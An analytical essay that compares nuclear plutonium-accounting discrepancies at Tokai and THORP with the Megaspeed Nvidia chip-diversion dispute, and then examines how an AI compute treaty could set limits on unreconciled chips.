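An alarm shows that too many chips are missing, but not where they went. Nuclear operators have had to find missing plutonium several times, including twice at Tokai in Japan and once, in 2005, at the THORP reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England. The closest equivalent for AI chips is the dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. Customs records show that Megaspeed imported far more chips than Nvidia is known to have found at Megaspeed's sites, and nobody has publicly accounted for the rest.

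### The steps after an alarm

An investigator can work through six steps, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Step | For plutonium | For chips |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck the records | Recalculate the balance from the original measurements | Rebuild the register from delivery and shipping papers |
| Recount | Weigh and sample again | Read every identifier again, with an inspector present |
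| Search | Look inside pipes, glove boxes and waste tanks | Open storerooms, crates and switched-off servers |
| Ask the other party to each transfer | Compare the sender's figures with the recipient's | Get lists of serial numbers from sellers, carriers, repairers and landlords |
| Seek independent evidence | Check seals, cameras and leak detectors | Check customs records, electricity use and the manufacturer's monitoring data |
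| Declare a result | Resolved or unresolved | Resolved or unresolved, for each serial number |

Before starting, the investigator should copy the register, the job logs and the shipping papers so nobody can alter them during the inquiry. It also helps to note when somebody outside the company last confirmed that the operator had each missing chip. If a repairer returned a chip in March and nobody could find it in December, the inquiry has to cover only nine months. If forty chips have the same last confirmed date and place, they probably left together.

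The operator will have done some of this before the accounts closed. The inspector should repeat it without relying on the same staff, who could miss the same storeroom again or be hiding something.

It makes more sense to start the search while clerks are still rechecking the records than to wait until they finish. Rechecking costs little and often explains the discrepancy, but it can take weeks, and a theft may continue in the meantime.

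"Resolved" can mean that an inspector has identified the chip, or that documents from an independent party show what happened to it. The second is weaker. The Millstone fuel rods probably went to a waste site, but nobody has seen them there. A chip with neither kind of evidence should stay unresolved, even if the operator's theory sounds reasonable.

### Dust in the glove boxes at Tokai

The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai opened in October 1988, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom. It made fuel for breeder reactors from mixed uranium and plutonium powder. Staff and machines handled the powder inside glove boxes, which are sealed chambers with glass panels. By 1994 the plant's accounts were about 70 kg of plutonium short. The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* said this was enough for nine atomic bombs, and reported that the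 Nuclear Control Institute had asked the US State Department to seek the plant's closure.

On 10 May 1994 Japanese officials confirmed that the plutonium had collected as dust inside 17 glove boxes. "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line," a spokesman for the operator said, according to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994). The gap had grown by an average of about 12.5 kg a year, or roughly one and a half significant quantities.

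This explained where the plutonium was, but left doubt about how much was there. Staff had to measure radiation to estimate how much dust was still stuck to the equipment. *Achievement of safeguards development at the plutonium fuel production facility* describes the automated instruments that the operator and Los Alamos National Laboratory had been working on for this since 1986. But an error of 12 per cent in an estimate of 70 kg is more than 8 kg, so somebody could have taken a bomb's worth of plutonium and the estimate might still have seemed to account for everything.

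Japan also had diplomatic reasons to settle the matter, as it was then pressing North Korea to account for all its radioactive material. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy*, Dr Takagi, a critic of the plant, said this was probably not diversion. But he warned that other countries might suspect it if the IAEA could not determine exactly where the plutonium was.

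The remedy was to recover the plutonium dust so that staff could measure it properly. Lyman has written that the operator spent about $100 million removing old glove boxes, recovering plutonium and installing new equipment, and that the gap was below 10 kg by late 1996.

The problem did not disappear completely. *Data*, a plutonium inventory compiled by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC, lists 11.8 kg of material unaccounted for (MUF) in 2004. Most of it was glove-box material that staff had measured late and then entered in the accounts. CNIC warned that such gaps could add up over the years, while the Japanese government pointed out that inspectors also rely on seals and surveillance.

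### The reprocessing plant's 206 kg

The neighbouring reprocessing plant had a larger gap. In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that the plant had produced 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it opened in 1977. The government denied that anyone had illicitly removed the material, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). The plant had extracted 6,890 kg, so the shortfall was 2.9 per cent of the expected total. It averaged a little over 8 kg a year, about one significant quantity.

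Officials compared the amount of plutonium the plant had extracted with an estimate of how much the spent fuel should have yielded. The gap is therefore closer to a cumulative shipper-receiver difference than to strict MUF, and an error in the estimate could produce it even if no plutonium was missing.

Officials could explain more than half of it at once. About 94 kg had gone into liquid waste and 29 kg had decayed into other elements, according to a report in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, which left 83 kg. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reports that in April the science ministry announced that the discrepancy had always been 59 kg and blamed a computational error for the higher figure. To reach 59 kg, the ministry must have done more than subtract the waste and the decay.

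The new figure was about 0.8 per cent of the expected total, within the 1 per cent error that the IAEA expects when a reprocessing plant closes its balance. But random errors should partly cancel over 25 years, so a steady bias in the measurements or estimates is a more likely cause than random error. The 59 kg is also still more than seven significant quantities.

The IAEA had evidence that did not depend on the ministry's calculations, which mattered because a government that revises its own shortfall down by 147 kg in two months invites suspicion. In 1996 the agency had agreed with Japan to take random samples of the highly radioactive liquid waste that the plant had sent to storage tanks in earlier years. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the agency expected Japan's corrected amounts to match its own data. Its director-general,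 Mohamed ElBaradei, remained confident that nobody had diverted any material.

The remedy was better measurement of the waste, which the IAEA was helping to introduce. This should prevent a similar gap in future, but it cannot correct the poor measurements of the 1980s. The 59 kg has an official explanation, and most of it may well be an accounting error, but inspectors could never physically check it.

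### The leak at THORP

At THORP, material really was missing, but staff spent a month treating the discrepancy as a paperwork mistake. The plutonium and uranium content of arriving spent fuel was calculated from the reactor's records. Staff then dissolved the fuel in acid and weighed and sampled the solution in one of two large accountancy tanks. The measured content was normally within 0.45 per cent of the calculated figure.

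A pipe feeding one of these tanks started to crack, possibly as early as July 2004, and broke completely in January 2005. Solution then ran onto the floor of a sealed, steel-lined cell before anybody had weighed it, so the accounts showed less material arriving in the tanks than expected from the reactor records. The dates below come from Nuclear Engineering International's summary of the operator's board of inquiry. A campaign is a batch of fuel for one customer.

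| Date | What the accounts showed | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | A difference of 0.59 per cent for one campaign | Treated it as minor |
| 17 March 2005 | A difference of 3 per cent for the next campaign | Had somebody else repeat the calculation, which confirmed it, but still suspected an error |
| 22 March | Normal early figures for a third campaign | Kept working and sped up the final calculations |
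| 13 and 14 April | Final differences of 3.9 per cent for the first campaign and 9 per cent for the third | Told operations managers and began to trace samples from the cell floor |
| 15 April | No new figures | Asked for a camera inspection that weekend |
| 18 April | About 19 tons of uranium missing | Had already postponed the inspection |
| 19 and 20 April | No new figures | Shut down the plant, sent in the camera and found the liquid |

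The independent check on 17 March should have settled the dispute over the arithmetic, but another 34 days passed before the liquid was discovered. Poor communication caused even the final delay. The safeguards staff wanted the inspection to take priority over production, but the operations managers did not know why and thought it unreasonable to ask the weekend shift to do all the work.

There was plenty of physical evidence by then. The cell had sumps, low points in the floor where leaked liquid would collect, and staff were supposed to sample them regularly. On 28 August 2004 a sample contained about 50 grams of uranium per litre. A computer link was down, so the laboratory faxed the result, and nobody entered it in the system until after the leak was discovered. Two more samples, in November and February, contained uranium, and nobody acted on those either. On several other occasions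 the sampling device collected nothing and staff did not try again.

The sump also had a level gauge, which had given more than 100 alarms over about eight months, mostly for low readings. In January 2005 it briefly recorded a sudden rise of 8 cm, but it had a history of erratic readings. The gauge still showed a normal level when the camera finally went in. Livens and Bodel write in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* that the float had stuck and that tapping its tube freed it.

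Staff ignored these signs because they did not believe the plant could leak. The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) reports that operators, safeguards staff and managers all thought a loss this large had to be a paperwork error. They had reason to know better, because in 1998 a leak had been found elsewhere that had gone unnoticed for years, and an internal inquiry had made 28 recommendations, mostly about sumps.

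The accounts revealed the leak that the detectors had missed. They were kept to show that the plant met its non-proliferation commitments, and Livens and Bodel note that nobody had designed them to detect leaks. The calculations could take more than a month after a campaign ended, while the safety case had assumed that staff would notice a leak within a few days.

Accounting may have helped cause the leak. The tanks hung from weighing devices, and jets stirred the solution so that samples would be representative. Burrows, Phillips and Milliken (2006), in *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield*, explain that from 1996 operators stirred for longer, and in partly filled tanks, to see whether this would make the measurements more accurate. The change made the tanks sway more, and engineers had earlier removed the blocks that would have restrained them. The feed pipe eventually broke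 from metal fatigue.

About 83,000 litres had leaked. The Department of Energy and the board of inquiry put the loss at about 19 tons of uranium, while Livens and Bodel give 22 tonnes, along with 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities. None of it left the building. The operator sampled the liquid, pumped it back into tanks and washed down the cell by June, so this discrepancy ended with the material under control.

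Although the material had been found, in February 2006 the European Commission, which enforces nuclear accounting rules in the European Union, warned the operator about its accounting and reporting across the Sellafield site. The Commission's *Decision 2006/626* (2006) states that it does not find that anyone lost or diverted nuclear material, but it required the operator to fix its procedures and then report evidence that the fixes had worked. A British court also fined the operator £500,000 for breaching its site licence, and the plant did not get permission to restart until January 2007.

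A separate discrepancy at Sellafield received less attention from the investigators. Inspectors found nearly 30 kg of plutonium unaccounted for in February 2005, according to the environmental news service edie, although this did not directly lead to the Commission's warning.

### Megaspeed's imports and Nvidia's count

Outsiders had to work out Megaspeed's imports from customs records. Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian records to calculate that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, between its launch in 2023 and November 2025. Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* repeats these findings. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, which left about 50,000 uncatalogued. At the average import price of about $34,000, those would be worth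 $1.7 billion.

The gap doesn't prove that 50,000 chips went to China. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* page cautiously describes Bloomberg's reporting as insinuating that Megaspeed has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it imported.

The two totals may also not be comparable. More than half of the imports were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so fewer than 68,000 were older chips, and a count of 86,000 must include at least 18,000 Blackwells. But Bloomberg reported that Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells when they visited Megaspeed's data centers. The figures may come from different visits, or may convert servers into chips in different ways. A Blackwell package can contain two processor dies, so counting dies in one list and packages in the other would produce a discrepancy even if no chips were missing.

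Dates could matter too. Another batch of Blackwells arrived about a month before Bloomberg published its findings. If Nvidia had done its count before they arrived, those chips would appear in the imports but not in the count.

Nvidia later gave a different explanation, that Megaspeed kept the missing hardware in other warehouses. An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that the company had inspected these separately and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but he declined to say whether the number in storage matched the number missing. Like the first explanation at the Tokai fuel plant, his answer gave a plausible location for the missing material but did not establish how much was there.

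The other parties to the transfers did not resolve the discrepancy. Nvidia's count of what its partners had sold to Megaspeed came up short, which is not surprising because Nvidia sells most of its data-center chips through distributors and server makers, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* points out. Two data center operators denied holding any of the hardware, which narrows the search but does not rule out warehouses that belong to others.

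In 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the company's dealings with Megaspeed normal. "We've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Even if this is true, the count shows only how many chips Megaspeed was using. It would have to be compared with the number Megaspeed should have had to show whether any were missing.

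### Official inquiries and the November audit

Officials have more access than journalists, but have published little. According to a joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice departments in November 2026, Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, sought Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and checked a site with Singaporean authorities the next month. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that agents also interviewed a senior Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department has since taken over the criminal investigation.

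The order of events made sense, because agents who already have the seller's records know what to look for. But only part of the result is public. The statement, as MeriTalk reports it, does not include the number of chips sold, found or missing.

Malaysia's trade ministry is investigating whether Speedmatrix, a local subsidiary of Megaspeed, re-exported AI hardware. After months of work, the ministry had not established whether it did, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that the hardware had left Malaysia. His statement would be more persuasive if the government had published a count of the hardware still there. Malaysia has required permits for exporting advanced American AI chips only since July 2025, so earlier shipments may have left fewer records.

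On 12 November 2026 Megaspeed announced that it had hired an American law firm to count all its GPUs and independently assess whether it had complied with export controls. Its chief executive, James Tan Yong Pong, said compliance had always been a priority. But Tom's Hardware reports that the company did not disclose how many GPUs it owned, which models they were, what American inspectors had examined or whether they had found violations.

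Such an audit could settle much of the dispute if the firm starts with a complete list of purchases. It would need serial numbers from the companies that sold or built the servers, because a list from Megaspeed could omit the chips in question. It would then need to read the identifiers at every site and trace any chips that Megaspeed had sold, returned or scrapped. If it only counted the chips it was shown, its total could be accurate and still leave the gap unexplained. Clients usually decide whether to publish their lawyers' findings, so American officials should ask for the underlying list as well as the conclusion.

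It may be hard to keep the chips in one place long enough to count them. In April 2026 Megaspeed's landlord at a Malaysian data center ended its contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer. If each chip used 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, that capacity could have run 34,000 to 46,000 chips. Any chips that were there have presumably moved, so an inventory from 2025 is a poor guide to where they are now.

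### The blacklisting

On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies to its trade blacklist, the Entity List. Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, quote the filing's reason, a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. This judgement about risk does not establish that Megaspeed diverted any particular chip, and it could be justified even if all 50,000 chips were accounted for.

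Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American export controls and other applicable laws. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) also reports the company's statement that Alice Huang left in August 2025. As of late November, the Justice Department had not charged Megaspeed, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. A Singapore unit of the Chinese technology company Alibaba was also listed. Alibaba called the listing erroneous and denied that the unit had diverted chips.

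Officials refuse licences to companies on the list by default. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argued that the listing would barely affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because most are made in Taiwan and Commerce had left out a provision that covers foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, at least about the most powerful chips, because a separate American rule already covers those wherever they are made.

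Either way, the listing affects Megaspeed's future purchases but doesn't help locate the chips it has already bought, and it may make them harder to find. NextShark reports that Malaysia plans to tell its data centers not to host or serve any of the seven companies. If Megaspeed has to move its servers while the law firm is counting them, investigators could lose track of chips that were never missing. Malaysia could avoid this by having an inspector record the serial numbers before any servers leave a building.

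### A rack in Shanghai

Later that week Bloomberg published a report that looked for restricted chips in China rather than checking whether any were missing from Megaspeed's sites. According to Freedom Bunker's summary, *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026), two Chinese companies had listed Nvidia servers in filings for loans to equip a project in Shanghai, at data centers linked to Alice Huang.

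One company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, as security for a $14 million loan. The other, Shanghai Kezhan, had listed a GB200 server when it borrowed $13.5 million in late 2025. The United States requires a licence to export GB300 racks to China. Bloomberg looked up the GB300 rack's serial number in a public warranty database and traced it to Gigabyte Technology, a Taiwanese server maker. Gigabyte said it complied with all applicable laws.

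This works because a lender wants to know exactly what it can seize if the borrower does not pay. A borrower who wants to use a rack as security therefore has a reason to record the right number, whereas a smuggler may remove labels to fool an export inspector. Warranty databases, loan filings and insurance policies could therefore help officials look for missing chips.

The trace still has gaps at both ends. A filing shows that the borrower claimed to have a rack with that number, but nobody has reported reading the number off the rack. At the other end, the database identified the manufacturer but not the buyer. To follow the rack further, investigators would need Gigabyte's sales record, then the records of each successive buyer until they reached the company that sent it to China. They would also need to know whether anybody had obtained an American licence, which Freedom Bunker describes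 as an open question.

Bloomberg said it had no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia hardware to the project. The connection with Alice Huang gives investigators a reason to compare the rack's serial number with Megaspeed's purchases, but it does not establish that the rack was among them. Even a match would explain only 72 of about 50,000 chips.

### What settled each case

| Case | Gap | Main evidence | Result |
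|---|---|---|---|
| Tokai fuel plant | About 70 kg of plutonium | Dust recovered from the equipment | Mostly located |
| Tokai reprocessing plant | 206 kg of plutonium, later 59 kg | Waste samples and a recalculation | Explained |
| THORP | 160 kg of plutonium, 19 to 22 tonnes of uranium | Camera inspection and recovery of the liquid | Located |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips | Nvidia's statement about warehouses | Unresolved |

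The strongest results came from finding the material and measuring it. At THORP, repeating the calculation made the loss more certain but could not show whether the cause was a leak or a theft. Investigators settled that with a camera within about a day. At the Tokai fuel plant, officials knew in 1994 where the dust was, but confirming that most of it was there took an expensive clean-up. The gap at the Tokai reprocessing plant was harder to close because much of the evidence lay in decades of poorly measured waste.

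The nuclear cases were also easier to investigate because plutonium that leaks or sticks to equipment stays inside the plant, where investigators had the legal right to look. Megaspeed's chips could be in any warehouse in several countries, held by companies with no duty to explain themselves to outsiders. Nvidia and Megaspeed know more than anybody else, but both would benefit from a finding that nothing was wrong. The operators at Tokai and THORP had similar interests, but outside inspectors could check their work.

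In one respect Megaspeed should be the easiest of the four to settle, because every chip has its own serial number. If Megaspeed declared that all 50,000 chips were in its warehouses and listed their serial numbers, an inspector who checked about 299 of them at random would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a shortfall of 500. The inspector would first have to compare the list with the server makers' sales records, since Megaspeed could otherwise fill it with chips that Nvidia had already counted elsewhere.

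## Choosing how many unreconciled chips to tolerate

Officials have to choose a limit on unreconciled chips, because a regime could hardly ignore a gap of 50,000 but would hardly shut a data center over a single missing chip. None of the published proposals for a compute regime appears to contain such a limit. The nearest figure is the 16 H100-equivalents in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but that limits how many chips anyone may group together outside a monitored site, not how many may go missing. The draft's commentary says only that few loose chips are likely to remain unaccounted for once governments have catalogued the larger clusters.

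Officials should first decide what a batch of missing chips must not be able to do, because that determines the goal quantity. They can then work out how much of that quantity honest losses would use up, and set the limit last.

### What missing chips could do

The IAEA bases its significant quantity on the amount of material in a bomb. The equivalent for chips has to be based on what the agreement forbids. Baker and colleagues consider rules for AI projects that use thousands of chips for several months. If the smallest forbidden project needed 2,000 chips, a goal quantity of 1,000 would let inspectors catch a diverter who had only half the chips needed, and 25 missing chips would matter little.

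The draft treaty forbids much smaller projects. It measures training in FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip performs). Developers would need approval to train a model with more than 10^22 FLOP and could not exceed 10^24 at all. The commentary calculates that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Each chip therefore performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP a day, and

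chips needed = FLOP ÷ (8.6 × 10^19 × days)

The table applies this formula to the draft's limits and to four published models. The estimates for the two DeepSeek models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B come from the draft. The estimate for xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run as of mid-2026, comes from Epoch AI.

| Training run | FLOP | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty's approval threshold | 10^22 | 2 |
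| Draft treaty's ban on training | 10^24 | 130 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 390 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 520 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | 650 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 65,000 |

These estimates are low because they assume that the chips run at half their peak speed with 8-bit numbers, which the draft calls realistic but optimistic, and because they leave out the experiments before a final run. A thief with a mixed collection of stolen chips would probably do worse.

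The goal quantity depends as much on how long a missing chip can run undetected as on the FLOP threshold. If inspectors close the accounts once a year, a chip that disappears in January can run until December before anyone misses it. Reaching 10^24 FLOP would take 32 H100s running for a year, or 130 running for a quarter. A regime that counts more often can therefore set a larger goal quantity.

The draft also bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP, and its definition of post-training includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. Sixteen H100s, few enough to escape monitoring, could reach that limit in 73 days. To enforce the ban by counting chips, inspectors would need a goal quantity below 16 H100s.

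Any figure officials choose will also go out of date. The draft cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a goal quantity of 1,000 chips would have to fall to about 37 after three years to give the same protection. Algorithmic progress is one of the draft's reasons for restricting AI research as well as chips.

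### Why a percentage alone fails

How many unreconciled chips a limit of, say, 0.1 per cent would allow depends on how many chips exist. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but this estimate is imprecise because it relies on a share that Epoch AI rounded to 3 per cent. Any share between 2.5 and 3.5 per cent would round to 3, and that range implies a stock of 19 to 26 million.

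There seems to be no newer published total, but growth rates allow a rough update. According to Epoch AI, the stock tripled during 2025, so about 15 million of the 22 million were new that year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued through 2026, sales that year would add about 37 million and bring the stock to nearly 60 million.

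| Share missing | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Rough figure, end of 2026 | Time for the 2025 amount to match Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 4,400 | 12,000 | 3.6 years |
| 0.1% | 22,000 | 59,000 | 9 months |
| 1% | 220,000 | 590,000 | 4 weeks |

Even the smallest of these shares is more than four times a goal quantity of 1,000. In 90 days, 4,400 H100s could do about 34 times as much training as the draft treaty allows in a single run.

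A fixed percentage also becomes a weaker limit every year. If the stock grows 2.7-fold and algorithms improve threefold in a year, the same percentage covers about eight times as much effective computing. The draft argues that governments must find existing chips as well as track new ones because the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their share of the total.

The total stock used to calculate the percentage is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and it does not subtract retired chips. With an error that large, 0.1 per cent of the 2025 stock could be anywhere from about 15,000 to 33,000. Operators could also argue over the unit, because Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit performance and the draft treaty uses 16-bit. The two usually give similar ratios, but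 a legal limit would have to specify one.

The smallest share in the table, 0.02 per cent, equals the invented rate of honest losses used earlier, one chip in 5,000. At that rate, honest operators would together have failed to account for 4,400 H100-equivalents of the 2025 stock. To keep honest losses worldwide to 1,000, operators could lose only one chip in 22,000. To keep them to a goal quantity of 17, operators could lose only one in 1.3 million, which no inventory is likely to achieve. A regime therefore cannot promise that fewer than a goal quantity of chips are missing worldwide, but it can try to ensure that no one party has collected that many.

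### Testing the rules on large and small operators

Officials could write the limit in several ways, and a rule that works for a large cloud company may fail for a university. The table applies five rules to one operator with a million chips and to 1,000 operators with 1,000 chips each. A million chips is a realistic figure for one operator. According to Epoch AI, five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That works out at an average of about three million H100-equivalents each.

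Innocent losses are again one chip in 5,000, so each half of the test has about 200 a year. "Hidden" is the number of chips that dishonest operators could take without exceeding the limit if they first waited to see how many innocent losses there were.

| Rule | One operator with 1 million chips | 1,000 operators with 1,000 chips each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year for each operator | 800 hidden a year | About 820 hidden a year, one per operator |
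| 1,000 chips a year for the whole country | 800 hidden a year | 800 hidden a year, by any of them |
| 0.1% a year for older chips, 0.03% for newer ones | 450 hidden a year | None hidden, but about 180 honest operators exceed the limit |
| Cumulative limit that never resets | About 50 hidden in five years | About 2,000 hidden in five years |
| No allowance, every chip explained | 200 inquiries a year | 200 inquiries a year |

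**A percentage for each operator.** The totals for the large and small operators are almost the same, but the risks differ. One dishonest management could hide 800 chips at the large operator, while the small ones would need about 820 separate conspiracies and a buyer who could deal with all of them. The rule is also slightly unfair to small operators, because each may lose only one chip and, in an average year, 17 or 18 honest ones would lose two or more.

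If the percentage applies to each site, the largest sites get the largest allowances. The biggest data center in August 2024 had the computing power of about 80,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, and by mid-2026 the biggest had that of roughly 700,000. A limit of 0.1 per cent would have allowed 80 missing chips at the biggest site in 2024 and 700 in 2026. Rounding can make the allowances for small sites too large. If officials round every site's allowance up to at least one chip, a company that splits a million chips among 10,000 sites may lose 10,000. The draft treaty would limit this by forbidding countries to spread chips over so many places that nobody can monitor them.

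**A cap for each country.** A fixed cap can match the goal quantity, but it ignores how many chips a country has. According to Epoch AI, about 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Those shares of the 2025 stock would be about 16 million and 2.2 million H100-equivalents. At one loss in 5,000, honest American operators would fail to account for about 3,200 and honest Chinese operators for 440. With a cap of 1,000, the United States would break the agreement every year without any cheating, while China could divert 560 H100-equivalents and still comply. A country with 10,000 could divert nearly a tenth of them and still comply.

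Such a cap would be hard to negotiate and to scale fairly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks which companies own chips, not where the chips are, and American cloud companies often build abroad. It also leaves smuggled chips out of its figures for China. A national limit would therefore need a register of chip locations. Even with a cap per country, the global total could be large. If 50 countries each stayed just under 1,000, nearly 50,000 chips could be missing.

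**Stricter limits for newer chips.** If the limit treated all models alike, a thief would take the newest chips. If half of the large operator's chips had two and a half times the performance of an H100, the 800 chips a thief could hide under the 0.1 per cent rule would match the performance of 2,000 H100s. The stricter rule in the table would cut this to 525, because at most 50 of the hidden chips could be new.

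The distinction also makes practical sense, because newer chips are easier to register and to check remotely, so honest operators should lose track of fewer of them. A strict rule for chips less than a year old would have covered about two thirds of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. But a small operator with 500 chips of each kind would be allowed to lose half an older chip and a seventh of a newer one, which in practice means none. About 180 of the 1,000 small operators would exceed the limit each year just by losing a chip.

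**A cumulative limit.** Under a yearly allowance, the 200 chips that went missing last year no longer count, although they may still be running somewhere. A fixed lifetime limit of, say, 1,000 would keep counting them, but the honest large operator would reach it in about five years. A better limit would equal the honest losses expected to date, plus a margin for chance from the Poisson test. For the large operator, that would be about 223 after one year and 1,050 after five. Over five years he could hide about 50 chips under this limit, compared with about 115 (23 a year) if it reset every year.

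Tying the limit to expected losses therefore accounts for most of the improvement over the 0.1 per cent rule, which would let the operator hide 4,000 chips in five years. The baseline for those losses has to be accurate. If it were 10 per cent too high, he could hide another 100 chips over the same period. The record would also have to follow a company through mergers and sales, or an operator could reset it by renaming his company.

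The cumulative limit is much weaker for small operators. An operator with 1,000 chips should lose about one chip over five years, but about 2 per cent of such operators would lose four or more by chance alone. Officials would therefore have to allow three losses, and 1,000 operators who each diverted the two extra chips could supply a buyer with about 2,000. Officials could detect this from the group's total losses, which would be about 3,000 instead of 1,000, but they could not tell from the total which operators to visit.

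With no allowance, investigators would have to explain every missing chip. At two days per inquiry, that would take two investigators most of a year in either case. The inquiries may be more useful at small operators, where a missing chip is rare and staff will probably remember what happened. The large operator loses about four chips a week, so a theft could pass as another routine report. Officials would still need to set a limit on how many inquiries may fail.

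A mixture of rules would probably work best. Every owner would have to explain each missing chip. Large operators would also have a cumulative limit on unreconciled chips, weighted by computing power. For small operators, officials would track the group's total and check whether the losses shared a carrier, repairer or buyer. No rule for unreconciled chips will help much if it is still easier to hide a theft by falsely writing the chips off.

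### Evidence that could justify a looser limit

A country might accept more missing chips if it had other ways to notice that someone was using them.

Electricity use is the most obvious sign of a secret site. Epoch AI gives a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts for the site with 700,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.6 kilowatts each. A secret site with 22,000 would need about 35 megawatts, which would be difficult to hide from a grid operator. One with 1,000 would need 1.6 megawatts, and one with 17 would need about 27 kilowatts, less than many fast chargers for electric cars. Power meters at declared sites would not help either, because 25 missing chips would reduce the consumption of a site with 100,000 by 0.025 per cent, far less than it changes with the workload.

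Intelligence agencies have a similar limitation. The draft treaty's commentary says that data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably also fairly easy. It describes detection as uncertain at 1,000 chips, and says that sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Intelligence could therefore justify tolerating more unreconciled chips if the agreement only tried to stop training runs as large as Grok 4's, but it would give little reassurance about the 130 chips that could be used to break the draft's training ban in three months.

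Missing chips are also less dangerous if nobody can bring them together. To build a supercomputer from a thousand chips lost by 1,000 operators, somebody would have to buy them, put them in servers and connect them with fast links. The draft relies on this difficulty, because it lets people keep any number of separate groups below 16 H100-equivalents as long as they do not combine them. Sixty-three groups just under that limit would together have the computing power of about 1,000 H100s.

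It is unclear how long this protection will last. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training, in which separate data centers work on one model, could let several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. They think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers. Those sites would still be far larger than 16 chips, and training across dozens of tiny sites would probably be slow. But an agreement that drove forbidden projects into hiding would give people a strong reason to improve distributed training.

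A better argument for tolerance comes from the checks on chips that are not missing. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center records what its chips do, lets inspectors verify the records and shows that the chip-hours left unverified are too few for a violation. Each missing chip adds 24 unverified hours a day. The draft's threshold for banned training is equivalent to about 280,000 H100 chip-hours, so 130 missing H100s would by themselves add that many unverified hours in 90 days.

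The same calculation applies to declared chips. If inspectors could not verify 1 per cent of the chip-hours at a site with 100,000 chips, the operator would have as much unexplained computing time as if 1,000 chips were missing. Spending millions to find the last 25 missing chips would make little sense in that case. Officials could set one limit for unverified chip-hours and count missing chips against it, which would direct their effort to whichever gap was larger. The two kinds of hours are not quite interchangeable, because an inspector can return to a declared chip later and check it more closely, which is impossible while a chip is missing.

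### When several checks fail together

Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification for large-scale AI: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure power and similar signals, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect that a complete version of each layer could verify compliance by itself. If so, a regime could tolerate a fairly loose chip count, because a diverter would still have to evade all these layers.

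Using several detection methods helps much less if they tend to miss the same diversions. Suppose three methods each miss 30 per cent of diversions. If they fail independently, all three miss the same diversion only 2.7 per cent of the time. But if one diversion in five is organised well enough to defeat all three, and each method still misses 30 per cent overall, all three fail about 20 per cent of the time.

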